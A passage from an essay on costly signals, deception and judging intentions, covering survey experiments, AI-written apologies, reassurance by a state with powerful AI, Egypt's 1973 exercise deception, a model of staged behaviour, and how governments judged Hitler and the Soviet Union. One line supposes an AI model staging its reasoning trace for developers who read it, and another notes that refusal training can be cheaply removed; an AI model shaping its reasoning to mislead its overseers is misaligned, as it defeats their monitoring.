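Trager's mechanism is less useful to an actor that wants to look harmless. A bluffer who makes a threat runs the risk that the other side will believe him and respond. Similarly, in Trager's example, an applicant for a job as a pilot has good reason not to exaggerate his flying hours, because he may have to fly the plane. A hostile state that offers reassurance runs no such risk, because it wants its neighbour to believe it and lower its guard.

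Trager lists other reasons, suggested by Jervis, why private statements might be informative. Some leaders may have moral scruples about lying, and a country that benefits from the international system may not want to damage the basic honesty that the system relies on. These reasons would apply to reassurances as well as threats, though an observer who suspects the worst of an actor is unlikely to put much trust in its scruples.

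### What the receiver has to know

The calculations so far assume that the observer knows what an act costs each type and what each type would gain, but observers usually have to guess. According to Snyder, Jervis's later work on game theory stressed that most game theory takes as given the things that matter most in a game, such as the players' preferences and how they perceive each other. *The Jervis Effect* (Immerman, Goddard and Labrosse, 2026) includes a chapter by Jonathan Mercer on the psychology of rational signalling. Psychology matters here because a cost can persuade only a receiver who notices it, sees it as a cost and thinks that a deceiver would have refused to bear it.

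To study how people judge costs, Quek recruited 1,707 American adults online in December 2017 and told them that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each participant read about one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly, and rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. For sunk, installment and tied-hands costs, a cost of 2 made the threat no more credible than a cost of 0, while a cost of 10 made it much more credible. A rational observer might well answer this way, because a small cost may not deter a bluffer.

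Reducible costs raised credibility even at the low level, and here it is harder to find a purely rational explanation. In the tied-hands version, X will lose 2 if it fails to carry out its threat and nothing if it carries it out. In the reducible version, X has already paid 2 and will get it back if it carries out the threat. In both versions X ends up level if it keeps its word and 2 worse off if it doesn't. The participants nevertheless seem to have responded to whether X had paid in advance. The evidence has a weakness, which is that an effect in one group and no clear effect in another is not as good as a direct comparison between the two. But if it holds up, two signals that give the sender the same incentives can differ in how far people believe them. (In an earlier experiment of Quek's, receivers were as likely to give way without a sunk-cost signal as with one.)

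### When thinking becomes cheap

Many everyday signals are costly because they take attention. Wojtowicz and DeDeo use the term "mental proof" for an observable action that certifies something unobservable about a person's mind, such as that they care or understand. They argue that these proofs work because people have limited mental capacity, and using it for one thing means not using it for another. They worry that AI systems that write well on request remove the need for this attention, so the writing no longer serves as proof.

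The main example is an apology. A good one acknowledges in detail what happened, recognises the harm and admits that it was wrong. Writing one takes effort, because the offender has to think about the other person for a while, and knowledge, because he has to understand what went wrong. Suppose that forgiveness is worth 10, and that writing the letter costs 4 for a friend who cares and 12 for a friend who doesn't, because he finds it tedious. Only the friend who cares will write one, so the letter distinguishes them. If a language model (an AI system that produces text) lowers the cost to 1 for both, both will send a letter, and it will no longer distinguish them.

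AI may also reduce the costs without making them equal, in which case Wojtowicz and DeDeo say that the act keeps some of its signalling power. In this example, if AI halves the costs to 2 and 6, the letter keeps that power only when less is at stake. It used to separate the two friends when forgiveness was worth between 4 and 12. Now it does so between 2 and 6, and if forgiveness is worth 10, both friends write.

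The second half of the apology, the understanding, works by a different principle, the proof of knowledge, which Wojtowicz and DeDeo take from cryptography. Someone who has the knowledge can always convince the person checking, and someone who lacks it almost never can. The observer is convinced because a person without the knowledge could not have done the same thing, not because of the effort involved, so this is closer to the weightlifter's feat than to a burnt banknote. AI weakens this kind of proof too. A job candidate who mentions an obscure fact about the firm's field may have worked in the field for years, or may have got the fact from a language model that morning.

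A thoughtful letter is moving from the table's hard-to-fake column to the easy one, though it remains an index to any reader who hasn't realised this. Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect that once everyone knows how easily a machine can imitate sincere belief, people will begin to discount beliefs that others sincerely hold. They cite an experiment by Ella Glikson and Omri Asscher, in which people found apologies less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when the writer had relied heavily on AI. Light help, such as fixing the spelling, had no such effect. This supports the view that readers care about the effort behind an apology. Wojtowicz and DeDeo do not test their prediction that readers will come to doubt even letters that people wrote entirely by themselves.

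If they are right, people with no other way to establish their credibility will lose the most. A student in a country without a working accreditation system could once impress a busy professor with a careful email. A student at a well-known university is less affected because he has a transcript and people to vouch for him. Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest clearer ways of telling human writing from AI writing, and wider access to institutions that establish trust. They also concede, following Spence, that some signalling is wasted effort, so losing it may sometimes be a gain. This seems more true of cover letters than of apologies.

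### Reassurance from a state close to powerful AI

In those examples AI makes faking easier, but it could also make a successful deception far more valuable. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a United States that seems likely to acquire powerful AI, meaning systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks, well before its rivals. The rivals may fear a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let one state get its way on everything and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible, but a rival that believes in it might start a preventive war while it still can. To avoid this, an American government that means no harm would have to convince rivals that it would not trample them, Patell and Guest's term for using the advantage to threaten their survival.

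They identify two reasons why this would be difficult. They call the first the power shift problem. How the United States behaves while other states can still constrain it may reveal little about how it would behave when they can't. Costs that look heavy now may look trivial later if AI makes the country vastly richer. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions change. In standard signalling models, a state's type is fixed, but governments leave office, and the people in them may change their minds, perhaps because of the power itself. Suppose a signal makes a rival 86% confident that the present government is benign, and the rival thinks that one in five benign governments would turn aggressive once they held such an advantage. The rival should then be only about 69% confident that the government it eventually faces will be benign, ignoring the chance that an aggressive government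 might become benign.

Patell and Guest assess Quek's four kinds of cost. Sunk costs are poor evidence of restraint. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to both a restrained government and an aggressive one, and the aggressive one expects to gain another 100 by trampling its rivals afterwards. The restrained government will spend up to 10 on reassurance and the aggressive one up to 110, so the aggressive government can match anything the restrained one will spend. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since both governments would have to bear them whatever they did with the advantage.

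Tying hands could work in principle, but the penalty for breaking the promise would have to be worth more than the 100. Patell and Guest doubt it would be. American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it, and other governments may no longer be able to punish a state that has grown stronger than they are. Breaking the promise would still hurt the state's reputation, but probably not enough to make the promise credible by itself.

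Reducible costs look better to Patell and Guest. The United States might place assets in escrow, recovering them if it keeps its promise and forfeiting them if it doesn't. With 120 in escrow, an aggressive government would lose 20 overall by trampling, so it would keep the promise too. The rival still wouldn't know which type it was dealing with, but it would have less need to know. Patell and Guest note that such arrangements have little precedent and that it may be impossible to make the sum large enough. Another difficulty is that someone would have to keep the assets from a state with a decisive advantage over everyone.

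They also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", which would remove the option of trampling. For example, the United States might build only AI systems that lack the dangerous capabilities, or that refuse to use them against other countries no matter who gives the order. This resembles an index more than a costly signal, since the reassurance would come from what the state was unable to do. But to believe it, rivals would need to check the American systems they knew about and satisfy themselves that there were no secret ones, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing power inside the United States. Checking a system once might not be enough, because anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse. And a system that is harmless in itself might help with research that leads to a weapon.

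Patell and Guest classify private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk but don't consider them worthless. Officials who keep stressing the same peaceful aims provide a little evidence about those aims. Regular contact also gives rivals fresh evidence as governments change, which helps with the type shift problem.

They argue that reassurance is worth trying because rivals may not need to be certain. A rival might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that it would use one to trample the rival. If the rival puts each of these at 50%, given the ones before, it sees a 12.5% chance of being trampled. Reassurance that lowered the third probability to 30% would lower the overall chance to 7.5%. Whether that is enough to prevent a war depends on how much risk the rival will tolerate, which the United States may also have to guess.

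## What happens when an index is known to be watched

An index helps an observer only if hostile actors can't or don't imitate it. Snyder lists the manipulation of indices among the subjects of Jervis's first book. An actor who learns which index an observer trusts has a reason to fake it, and an observer who expects this will trust the index less. Honest actors then find it harder to convince anyone. Developers who read an AI model's reasoning trace face the same problem if the model can anticipate its readers.

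When an actor discovers what the observer trusts, *c* rises in the earlier formula for the likelihood ratio, where it stands for the share of the remaining hostile actors who would stage the behaviour. In the running example, seeing the act justified a belief of 86% without staging, but only 60% once a third of those actors staged it. An observer who hasn't noticed the staging will still believe 86% and trust too much, while one who wrongly suspects it will believe 60% and trust too little. The act looks the same in both cases, so the observer can't tell from it which mistake they are making.

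Military planners have a lot of experience finding out what an enemy trusts. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a study for the CIA, describes the planner's job as planting clues that the enemy will assemble into a story for himself. A government that wants to hide a coming landing might let the enemy learn that the general who would lead it is away, reduce its radio traffic, and unload ships where the enemy can photograph them. The enemy knows that ships are loaded before a landing, so he concludes that none is coming soon. The planner then watches how the enemy reacts and adjusts the clues. If the enemy realises he is being watched, he can fake his reactions.

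Expecting deception doesn't necessarily help observers judge correctly. Daniel and colleagues mention a survey of ten cases in which valuable secrets seemed to fall into an adversary's hands. Five were genuine and five were plants. The recipients believed all five plants and dismissed four of the genuine ones as too blatant to be real, so they judged only one case in ten correctly, which is worse than chance. Daniel and colleagues suggest that the deceivers may have taken care to make the losses look plausible. Someone who really loses a briefcase doesn't prepare a good explanation for it. Ten cases are very few, though, and historians may be more likely to remember the embarrassing ones.

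### Egypt's exercises before October 1973

Egypt and Syria surprised Israel when they attacked on the afternoon of 6 October 1973, although both had massed their armies in front of the Israeli lines. The military historian Tal Tovy explains in *From Maneuvers to War* why Egypt needed the surprise. Its army would be very vulnerable while crossing the Suez Canal, and it first had to bring up bridging equipment and train for the crossing. Israel's army consisted mainly of reservists, and its plans assumed 24 to 48 hours' warning in which to call them up and attack Egypt's air defences.

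Egypt could not hide preparations on that scale, so it passed them off to Israel as exercises. The Soviet Union had done the same with its build-ups before it invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. RIEAS, a research institute in Athens, notes that Egypt had been holding real exercises for years, and according to HistoryNet its movements in 1973 looked little different from its usual autumn manoeuvres.

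Israeli military intelligence also had a theory, known as "the Concept", that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike targets deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israeli intelligence did not expect Egypt to have the necessary weapons before 1975 or 1976, so an attack seemed unlikely. The theory overlooked the possibility of a limited war. In October 1972 the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, decided to fight for a strip only eight to twelve kilometres wide on the far bank of the canal, where Egyptian anti-aircraft and anti-tank weapons could protect his troops.

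Sadat ordered a study of Israeli thinking about security. Israel had never published a formal doctrine, so Egyptian analysts learned what Israel trusted largely from interviews its leaders had given to the press. An election due in October 1973 produced many more interviews. Ahram Online's *Strategic deception in the October War* dates the first discussion of the deception plan to a meeting on 1 July 1972, where Sadat stressed that Egypt should seem to have no intention of fighting in the foreseeable future.

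Sadat had already threatened war and not fought. He had called 1971 "the Year of Decision", but nothing happened that year, and he made more threats in 1972. Israeli intelligence came to regard him, in the words of the Jewish Virtual Library, as "a case of crying wolf".

The most serious alarm came in the spring of 1973. Reports reached Israel that Egypt was moving artillery and bridging equipment to the canal and might attack in mid-May. The Israeli army went on high alert, called up some reservists, set up a new armoured division and moved supplies closer to the front. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, insisted that war was very unlikely. When May passed without one, the army stood down and Zeira's reputation grew. Tovy says it is unclear whether Egypt had intended to attack. If it had but called it off, the lack of an attack was poor evidence for Zeira's theory.

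Over the following months an Egyptian team fed stories to Arab and foreign reporters about badly maintained equipment, how much the army had suffered since Sadat expelled its Soviet advisers in 1972, and quarrels between Egypt and Syria. The stories fitted what the Israelis already believed, and some were partly true, since the army had been in poor shape after the advisers left. Egypt also seemed to be turning to diplomacy. Its foreign minister met his American counterpart several times without knowing about the deception, so he could not reveal it by accident.

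The Egyptian press announced that the autumn exercise would run from 1 to 7 October. A CIA bulletin of 5 October described the activity as perhaps "on a somewhat larger scale and more realistic than previous exercises", but concluded that Egypt did not seem to be preparing an offensive. Charles Allen, who co-wrote the bulletin, read it aloud at a conference covered by the public radio station WMRA (2013). He thought Israeli intelligence's vigorous answers to American queries had a tremendous effect on the agency's view. American agreement was therefore weak support for the Israeli assessment, since it came partly from the Israelis themselves.

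On the Syrian front, Israeli aerial photographs showed about 850 tanks in forward positions, up from 250 in May. Israeli analysts explained the Egyptian build-up as an exercise and again called the risk of war low. Early on 6 October a trusted agent of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, warned that war would begin later that day. According to The Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming*, the Israelis expected the attack at six in the evening, but it came at two.

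Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that Egypt will attack in any given autumn, and that it would certainly mass troops on the canal first. If Egypt also masses troops for exercises in only one peaceful autumn out of twenty, seeing them there should raise his estimate to 51%. If it holds the exercises every autumn, his estimate should stay at 5%. Annual exercises therefore make massed troops useless as an index, whether Egypt holds them to train its soldiers or to dull Israeli suspicions.

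But the analysts had more to go on than the presence of troops. If only one peaceful autumn in five brought an exercise as large and realistic as this one, their estimate of the chance of war should have risen to 21%, which is high for a country that needs a day or two to call up its army. RIEAS similarly says that Israel should have asked whether it was seeing something routine or something new. In a December 1973 review of their own performance, the American agencies called the evidence "plentiful" and "ominous" (cited in CIA 2012) and their conclusions "simply, obviously, and starkly" wrong (quoted in Penney, *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*).

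It is hard to say how much the exercises contributed to the mistake. Rezk, in *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur 'intelligence failure'*, argues that British and American analysts understood Sadat's intentions well and that misjudging Egypt's military capability mattered more. Daniel and colleagues say the Israelis would "perhaps" have been just as confident without any deception. The Concept alone might have been enough. But the exercises did give analysts who already thought war unlikely an innocent explanation for what they saw.

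### A model of staging

An observer who discounts a behaviour can still learn from it, depending on how much actors differ in their ability to stage it. Goffman's crofter's wife, for example, judged how much a visitor liked her food by how quickly he ate it. If all her visitors knew this, whether she could still learn anything from their speed would depend on how much they differed in their ability to fake an appetite.

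Let *t* be how much a visitor likes the food, the trait the observer wants to know. It has variance 1 across visitors. Let *w* be the weight the observer gives to eating speed, so that each extra unit of speed raises her estimate of *t* by *w*. Let *g* be the visitor's skill at staging enthusiasm, which is independent of *t* and has variance *v*.

A visitor who speeds up by *s* units gains *ws* in her opinion. Suppose that the effort costs him *s*²/(2*g*), so staging gets harder the more he does of it and is easier for skilled visitors. He keeps speeding up until the next bit of speed costs as much as it earns, which happens when *s*/*g* = *w*. He therefore stages *s* = *wg*, and she sees

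*x* = *t* + *wg*

If she ignored eating speed, nobody would stage it. The more she relies on it, the more they do.

Now she has to choose her weight. The best straight-line estimate of *t* from *x* gives *x* a weight equal to the covariance of the two divided by the variance of *x*. Because skill is independent of liking, the covariance is just the variance of *t*, which is 1. The variance of *x* is 1 + *vw*². Her best weight is therefore

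*w* = 1 / (1 + *vw*²)

The weight appears on both sides because it affects how much visitors stage, and their staging affects the best weight. Multiplying out gives *w* + *vw*³ = 1, which has exactly one solution for any *v*.

Her remaining error is the part of the variance of *t* that *x* doesn't explain, 1 − 1/(1 + *vw*²), which equals 1 − *w* at the solution. The error ranges from 0, when she knows exactly how much each visitor likes the food, to 1, when she has learned nothing.

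If *v* = 0, every visitor stages equally well, so *w* is 1 and the error is 0. For example, if everyone has a skill of 3, they all eat 3 units faster than they would naturally, so she subtracts 3 and knows exactly what each of them thinks of the food.

If *v* = 2, then *w* is about 0.59, because 0.59 + 2 × 0.59³ is about 1. The error is 0.41, so she removes 59% of her uncertainty even though every visitor knows that she is watching and stages accordingly. Even if skill varied a hundred times as much as liking, she would give eating speed a weight of 0.2, and the error would be 0.8. Her weight never reaches zero, because as it falls the visitors stage less and eating speed becomes a better guide to liking.

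### Everyone performs and it fools no one

The case with *v* = 0 is close to Bengt Holmström's model of career concerns, in which managers work hard so that employers will think them able. Employers see only results, which depend on ability, effort and luck. But they can work out how hard someone in the manager's position would try and allow for it, so on average they judge the manager's ability correctly.

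The managers still can't stop. In the dinner example, each visitor gains 3 by staging 3 units of speed and gives up 1.5 to do it. If one of them ate at his natural pace, his host would still subtract 3 and conclude that he liked the food much less than he does. He would keep the 1.5 but lose the 3. An honest actor has to perform because observers already assume that he is performing. This puts a benign government at a disadvantage if it refuses on principle to take part in the usual displays of friendship.

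Holmström's managers produce something with their extra effort, whereas nobody benefits from the faster chewing. Observers may gain from staged behaviour when it is productive. If a state removes its troops from a border just to look peaceful, its neighbour is still safer while they are gone.

### When some perform better than others

Observers lose information when actors differ in how well they stage their behaviour. A fast eater may love the food or may be a good actor, and the observer can't correct for the acting because its amount varies from person to person in a way she can't see. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, model actors who differ in both their natural action (what they would do if no one were drawing conclusions) and their gaming ability. In this model, stronger incentives make behaviour reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

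They also find that showing the behaviour to additional observers can make it less informative for the existing ones. In the dinner example, suppose a neighbour comes to watch too, and the visitors care equally about both women's opinions. At any given weight, the visitors now stage twice as much. With *v* = 2, the weight falls from 0.59 to 0.42 and the error rises from 0.41 to 0.58, so the crofter's wife learns less about who likes her food. By the same logic, a government might learn less from a rival's military parade if the whole world were watching than if it were the only observer.

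### Deciding in advance to look less

So far the observer has used the best weight for the behaviour she sees, but she can do better by committing to a lower one. Frankel and Kartik (2019) prove this in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* for a model that includes the dinner example as a special case.

For any weight *w* that she announces and keeps to, she subtracts the average amount of staging and multiplies what is left by *w*. Her estimate then misses the truth by (1 − *w*)*t* − *w*²(*g* − average *g*). The two parts are independent, so their variances add:

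error = (1 − *w*)² + *vw*⁴

The first term is what she loses by underusing real information, and the second is what she loses to staging. With *v* = 2, some possible weights give these results:

| Weight | Lost by underusing | Lost to staging | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.003 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

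The best weight is 0.5, because total error is smallest where *w* + 2*vw*³ = 1, and 0.5 + 4 × 0.125 = 1. Frankel and Kartik explain why a small reduction from 0.59 helps. At 0.59 she is already making the best use of the behaviour in front of her, so a slightly lower weight does almost no harm to how well she uses it. The lower weight also makes visitors stage less, which makes their behaviour more informative.

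The promise is hard to keep. Once visitors have eaten believing that her weight is 0.5, the best weight for interpreting them is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.25), or 0.67, which would cut her error for that evening to 0.33. But if visitors learn that she does this, they will stage more, and she will end up back at a weight of 0.59 with an error of 0.41.

An observer who starts by trusting the behaviour completely and then adjusts to what she sees would also reach the same weight eventually, but with large swings. Her weight would go from 1 to 0.33, 0.82, 0.43 and 0.73 before settling. While she trusts the behaviour completely, her error is 2, twice what it would be if she ignored it.

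Frankel and Kartik think that a dominant search engine could commit to responding less to features of web pages that owners can manipulate. Colleges that compete for students would find this harder, because each would do better by making full use of test scores, even though this encourages students to study for the test and makes scores less accurate for all the colleges. Governments resemble the colleges in that an intelligence agency is expected to give its best estimate from the evidence it has, and a minister would be unlikely to thank it for giving some of that evidence less weight.

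An observer might get round this by arranging to see less. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) proves that in a large class of games where the choice is between two actions, an observer who limits what she can see does as well as one who can commit to her actions. How she limits it matters. If the crofter's wife merely sat further away, so that random error with variance 0.5 blurred her view, her weight would fall to 0.5 without any promise. But her error would be 0.5, worse than if she had watched closely, because the blur destroys more information than it saves by discouraging staging.

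### Where the model fails

The model assumes that skill at staging is unrelated to the trait. Frankel and Kartik give an example where this is doubtful, in which online sellers who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on the product. Hostile actors may likewise have more practice at looking friendly than friendly ones do. If the correlation between friendliness and staging skill is −0.5, and *v* is still 2, the error rises from 0.41 to 0.65. Committing to a weight of about 0.44 lowers it to 0.54. Committing therefore helps more than it does when the two are uncorrelated, but the observer is still much worse off. Skill and the trait can also be positively correlated, as when well-prepared students have better access to test coaching, and then the behaviour is more informative.

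It also assumes that the observer doesn't care about staging skill in itself. But a general judging how dangerous an enemy is might well care how good that enemy is at deception. If the observer does care about skill, committing to a lower weight can be a mistake. In the special case used here, Frankel and Kartik find that once skill makes up more than about 38% of what she is trying to judge, she should commit to a weight above the solution, whether that is 0.59 or another value.

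The model puts no limit on how far a visitor can go, but real behaviour often has one. If there is a fastest speed at which anyone can eat, and all the moderately keen visitors reach it, they pool, and the observer can't tell them apart even if they are all equally good at staging.

She also has to know how much staging skill varies. If *v* is 2 and she thinks it is 0, she gives eating speed a weight of 1 and her error is 2. If she thinks it is 100, her weight is 0.2 and her error is 0.64. Too much suspicion produces the smaller error in this case, but if all visitors stage equally well, it still gives her an error of 0.64, while a trusting observer would have none.

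The model assumes that an actor stages less when the observer stops paying attention, and this assumption fits Egypt's exercises least well. An army needs to train whether or not its neighbour is watching, so the exercises would not have become more informative if Israel had decided in advance to pay less attention, and Israel would have gained nothing by it. The model also assumes that the harm from a mistake depends only on its size, but Egypt needed Israel to be wrong only once.

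## What governments have relied on

In 1973 Israel's analysts relied on a theory about which weapons Egypt needed before it would fight. To find out what other governments have relied on, Yarhi-Milo read more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. She studied how Britain judged Nazi Germany from 1934 to 1939, and how the United States judged the Soviet Union under President Jimmy Carter and again in Ronald Reagan's second term, as the Cold War was ending. For each period she recorded whether officials thought the rival was expansionist (determined to extend its power), opportunistic (glad to gain but unwilling to sacrifice much for it) or content with things as they were, and what reasons they gave.

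### Three predictions

The capabilities thesis predicts that officials will watch the size of a rival's armed forces, and the behaviour thesis predicts that they will watch other costly acts, such as joining a binding institution, pulling troops out of a weaker country or signing an arms control treaty. A treaty to scrap missiles can show which thesis fits an official. An official who judges by behaviour should change his mind when the rival signs, while one who judges by capabilities should wait until the missiles are gone.

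Yarhi-Milo proposed a third view, the selective attention thesis, in which different observers rely on different evidence. Leaders interpret events through their existing beliefs about the rival and give extra weight to vivid information, which is concrete, first-hand and emotionally involving. A president will remember how another leader looked when he made a promise, and may never read the missile numbers in his briefing book. Intelligence services spend most of their effort counting weapons, which can be observed at known bases and during exercises. When asked about intentions, they tend to answer with what they know about weapons.

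In each case she checked whether officials' beliefs changed when the evidence changed, and whether they cited that evidence when they explained their views. Their explanations matter because a rival may build up its forces just as officials grow more suspicious of it for some other reason.

### Carter and his advisers

American officials agreed that the Soviet Union was growing stronger in the late 1970s. Its costly actions gave conflicting evidence about its intentions. In June 1979 it signed the SALT II treaty, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, but it also became involved in 26 conflicts between 1975 and 1980 and sent its own forces into Ethiopia and Afghanistan.

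Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, came into office more suspicious of Moscow than his colleagues. In February 1978 he sent the president a table that classified Soviet behavior as benign, neutral or malignant. The table left out Soviet weapons, although the arms build-up would have supported his case. By early 1979 he was sure that the Soviet interventions in Africa were part of a grand design. The secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought Moscow was exploiting opportunities as they arose, and Carter wavered between the two views.

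Carter said the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else since he took office. Yarhi-Milo thinks the cost of the invasion explains only part of his reaction. Six months before it, Carter had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna and come home believing that they understood each other. When Brezhnev claimed that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, Carter took it as an insult to his intelligence. Vance, who did not feel betrayed, called the invasion an aberration with a mainly defensive motive, and still thought so long afterwards.

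The documents show that Carter was angry, but they can't show that he would have judged differently if he had been calm. The invasion was also the first time the Soviet Union had used its own forces outside the Warsaw Pact, its alliance in Eastern Europe, to restore a friendly regime. A president who had never met Brezhnev might well have changed his mind too.

The intelligence agencies disagreed about Soviet aims. The CIA and the State Department's analysts thought the Soviets were opportunistic, while the military agencies thought they were expansionist. But they all inferred Soviet aims from military strength. Agencies that rated Soviet forces highly expected an aggressive foreign policy, and those that rated them lower expected a more moderate one. Their joint reports, the National Intelligence Estimates, hardly mentioned the treaty or the interventions as evidence of long-term aims.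 George Tenet, a later director of the CIA, said that intelligence is always better at "counting heads than divining what is going on inside them".

Counting missiles was less objective than it looked. To predict how many missiles the Soviet Union would have in ten years, analysts had to assume something about its intentions, and they then used the prediction as evidence of those intentions. An analyst who assumed that Moscow sought superiority would predict a large force, which would seem to confirm his assumption.

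### Reagan and Gorbachev

The late 1980s should have been an easy test for the behaviour thesis, because the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, took a series of costly steps. In 1987 he accepted a treaty on intermediate-range missiles that required the Soviet Union to give up more than the United States did. In 1988 he began to withdraw troops from Afghanistan and proposed competitive elections with secret ballots.

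These steps helped persuade Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz. To them, the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant Moscow had abandoned its claim that a country under its control could never break away. But Reagan also relied on things that required little sacrifice from Gorbachev. Reagan met him at four summits, came to think of him as a friend, and said in public and in private that these meetings had shaped his judgement. He was also impressed when people whose names he had privately given Gorbachev began to receive permission to emigrate.

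Reagan announced some of his tests in advance. From 1987 he publicly asked Gorbachev to withdraw from Afghanistan, release dissidents and ease the rules on emigration and religion. Announcing a test makes it easier for the other side to fake its response, though these acts would do some good even if Gorbachev did them only for show.

Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defence until late 1987, wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal meant that the Soviet Union had given up its long-term aggressive designs. In a 2002 interview he still described Gorbachev as a committed Communist. If Weinberger's index was Gorbachev's ideology, Gorbachev could have reassured him only by renouncing it.

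The intelligence agencies had a more detailed reason for doubt. They thought the Soviet economy was in trouble and that Gorbachev knew it. A hostile leader in his position would want a quiet decade to rebuild, so he would offer arms control, weaken Western support for new weapons, and later resume the rivalry in a stronger position. On this theory, a hostile Gorbachev would make much the same concessions as a friendly one, so the concessions have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The reasoning is coherent, and the economic trouble was real. But the theory can explain nearly any concession, because a larger one can be taken as evidence that a hostile leader needs the pause more.

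The estimates therefore treated Gorbachev's proposals as tactics. Reagan and Shultz had changed their minds by mid-1988, and the agencies took about a year longer. An estimate published five days after the fall of the Berlin Wall in November 1989 still described the Warsaw Pact's intentions as hostile. Shultz later said that he had placed little confidence in the agencies' reports on the Soviet Union.

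### Chamberlain and Hitler

Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, had concluded by mid-1934 that Hitler meant to overturn the settlement in Eastern Europe. He relied largely on Hitler's writings, official speeches, broadcasts and what German schools taught. Vansittart had some reason to treat this material as an index, even though a theorist of costly signals would call most of it cheap talk. Hitler was addressing Germans, and the material did him no good abroad.

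When German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936, in breach of the Treaty of Versailles, Vansittart and the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, concluded that Germany would not respect its commitments. Neville Chamberlain, then a member of the Cabinet, continued to think its aims were limited. In March 1938, after Germany had annexed Austria, Chamberlain, by then prime minister, again thought its aims were limited. He reasoned that Hitler wanted to bring all Germans into one state and so would not want the whole of Czechoslovakia.

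In July 1937 Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, chose as his index the naval agreement of 1935, which limited the size of Germany's fleet. He was disinclined to believe that Germany had aggressive intentions towards Britain unless it broke the agreement. Germany renounced it in April 1939, six weeks after occupying Prague. Because the agreement limited only the fleet, Germany could keep to it while seizing territory on land.

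Chamberlain met Hitler three times in September 1938, during the crisis over the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. He wrote to his sister that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face, but had the impression of "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Some ministers pointed to the promises Hitler had already broken. The foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, had also begun to change his mind, and Chamberlain told him this was a horrible blow.

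German troops occupied the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939. This demanded little more of Germany than its earlier steps, but it was much better evidence of its intentions. Germany would have taken Austria and the Sudetenland whether it wanted only to unite Germans or to dominate Europe, but it had a reason to take Prague only if its aims went beyond uniting Germans. Halifax made this point when he called it the first time that Germany had used its shock tactics to dominate non-Germans. Chamberlain also stressed that Hitler had broken assurances he had given him personally.

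Britain's Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, reasoned from Germany's military readiness. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. In November the British military attaché in Berlin, also reasoning from readiness, correctly thought Germany would probably go to war in the autumn of 1939, when its forces would reach their peak. Yarhi-Milo is cautious about this part of her evidence, because political intelligence was the Foreign Office's job and the Chiefs had less reason to discuss anything except arms.

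### Who judged correctly

Yarhi-Milo studied what officials relied on, not which of them were right. Judging that would have required establishing what the leaders in Berlin and Moscow believed their own intentions to be. Her study therefore gives little help in choosing a method. Reagan and Chamberlain both trusted their impressions of a leader they had met, with very different results. Vansittart and Weinberger were both slow to be reassured, but Vansittart's doubts look much better justified in hindsight.

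She reads the disagreements as evidence of bias, and in some cases she is probably right. But officials with different starting beliefs can disagree about an event even if each of them reasons well. As she notes, we can tell biased observers from rational ones by finding people who start with the same beliefs and checking whether the same evidence changes their beliefs equally. Such pairs are rare in the archives, and Brzezinski and Vance started with different beliefs.

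Her cases still count against two simple accounts of how governments judge intentions. In all three, civilian leaders did not treat the size of a rival's forces as their main evidence of its long-term aims. Leaders also rarely agreed on which acts were convincing, even when the acts clearly involved sacrifice. However, all three cases involve democracies judging dictatorships, because she lacked comparable records from the dictatorships.

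### Prior attitudes in an experiment

Experiments can provide the controlled comparisons that archives lack. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) ran two survey experiments on members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The results were consistent with their expectation that people's general outlook on foreign policy affects whether they see a concession as costly and reassuring. The people who became more trusting were mostly those who had needed reassurance least, so costly signals polarized opinion.

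An invented example shows why this result is awkward for the standard theory. Suppose a dove thinks there is a 60% chance that a rival is benign, and a hawk thinks there is a 20% chance. Both see a concession with a likelihood ratio of 3. The dove should move to 82% and the hawk to 43%, which leaves the gap between them about the same. If the hawk instead gives the concession a ratio of 1, he stays at 20%, and the gap grows from 40 points to 62. More such concessions will widen it further until the dove is nearly certain.

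The hawk may be reasoning well from a different theory, like the officials who disagreed about what riots meant. Even so, to predict how reassuring its act will be, a government has to know who is watching as well as what the act costs. The experimental findings may not apply to officials, because the participants were members of the public and did not have to answer for their mistakes.

### Rebel leaders and nuclear programmes

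A plant that enriches uranium can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so other governments have to guess what its owner wants. They have guessed wrong in both directions. In July 1972 an American telegram reported that India had no current plans for nuclear weapons, but India tested a nuclear explosive two years later. In an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had continued its weapons programmes.

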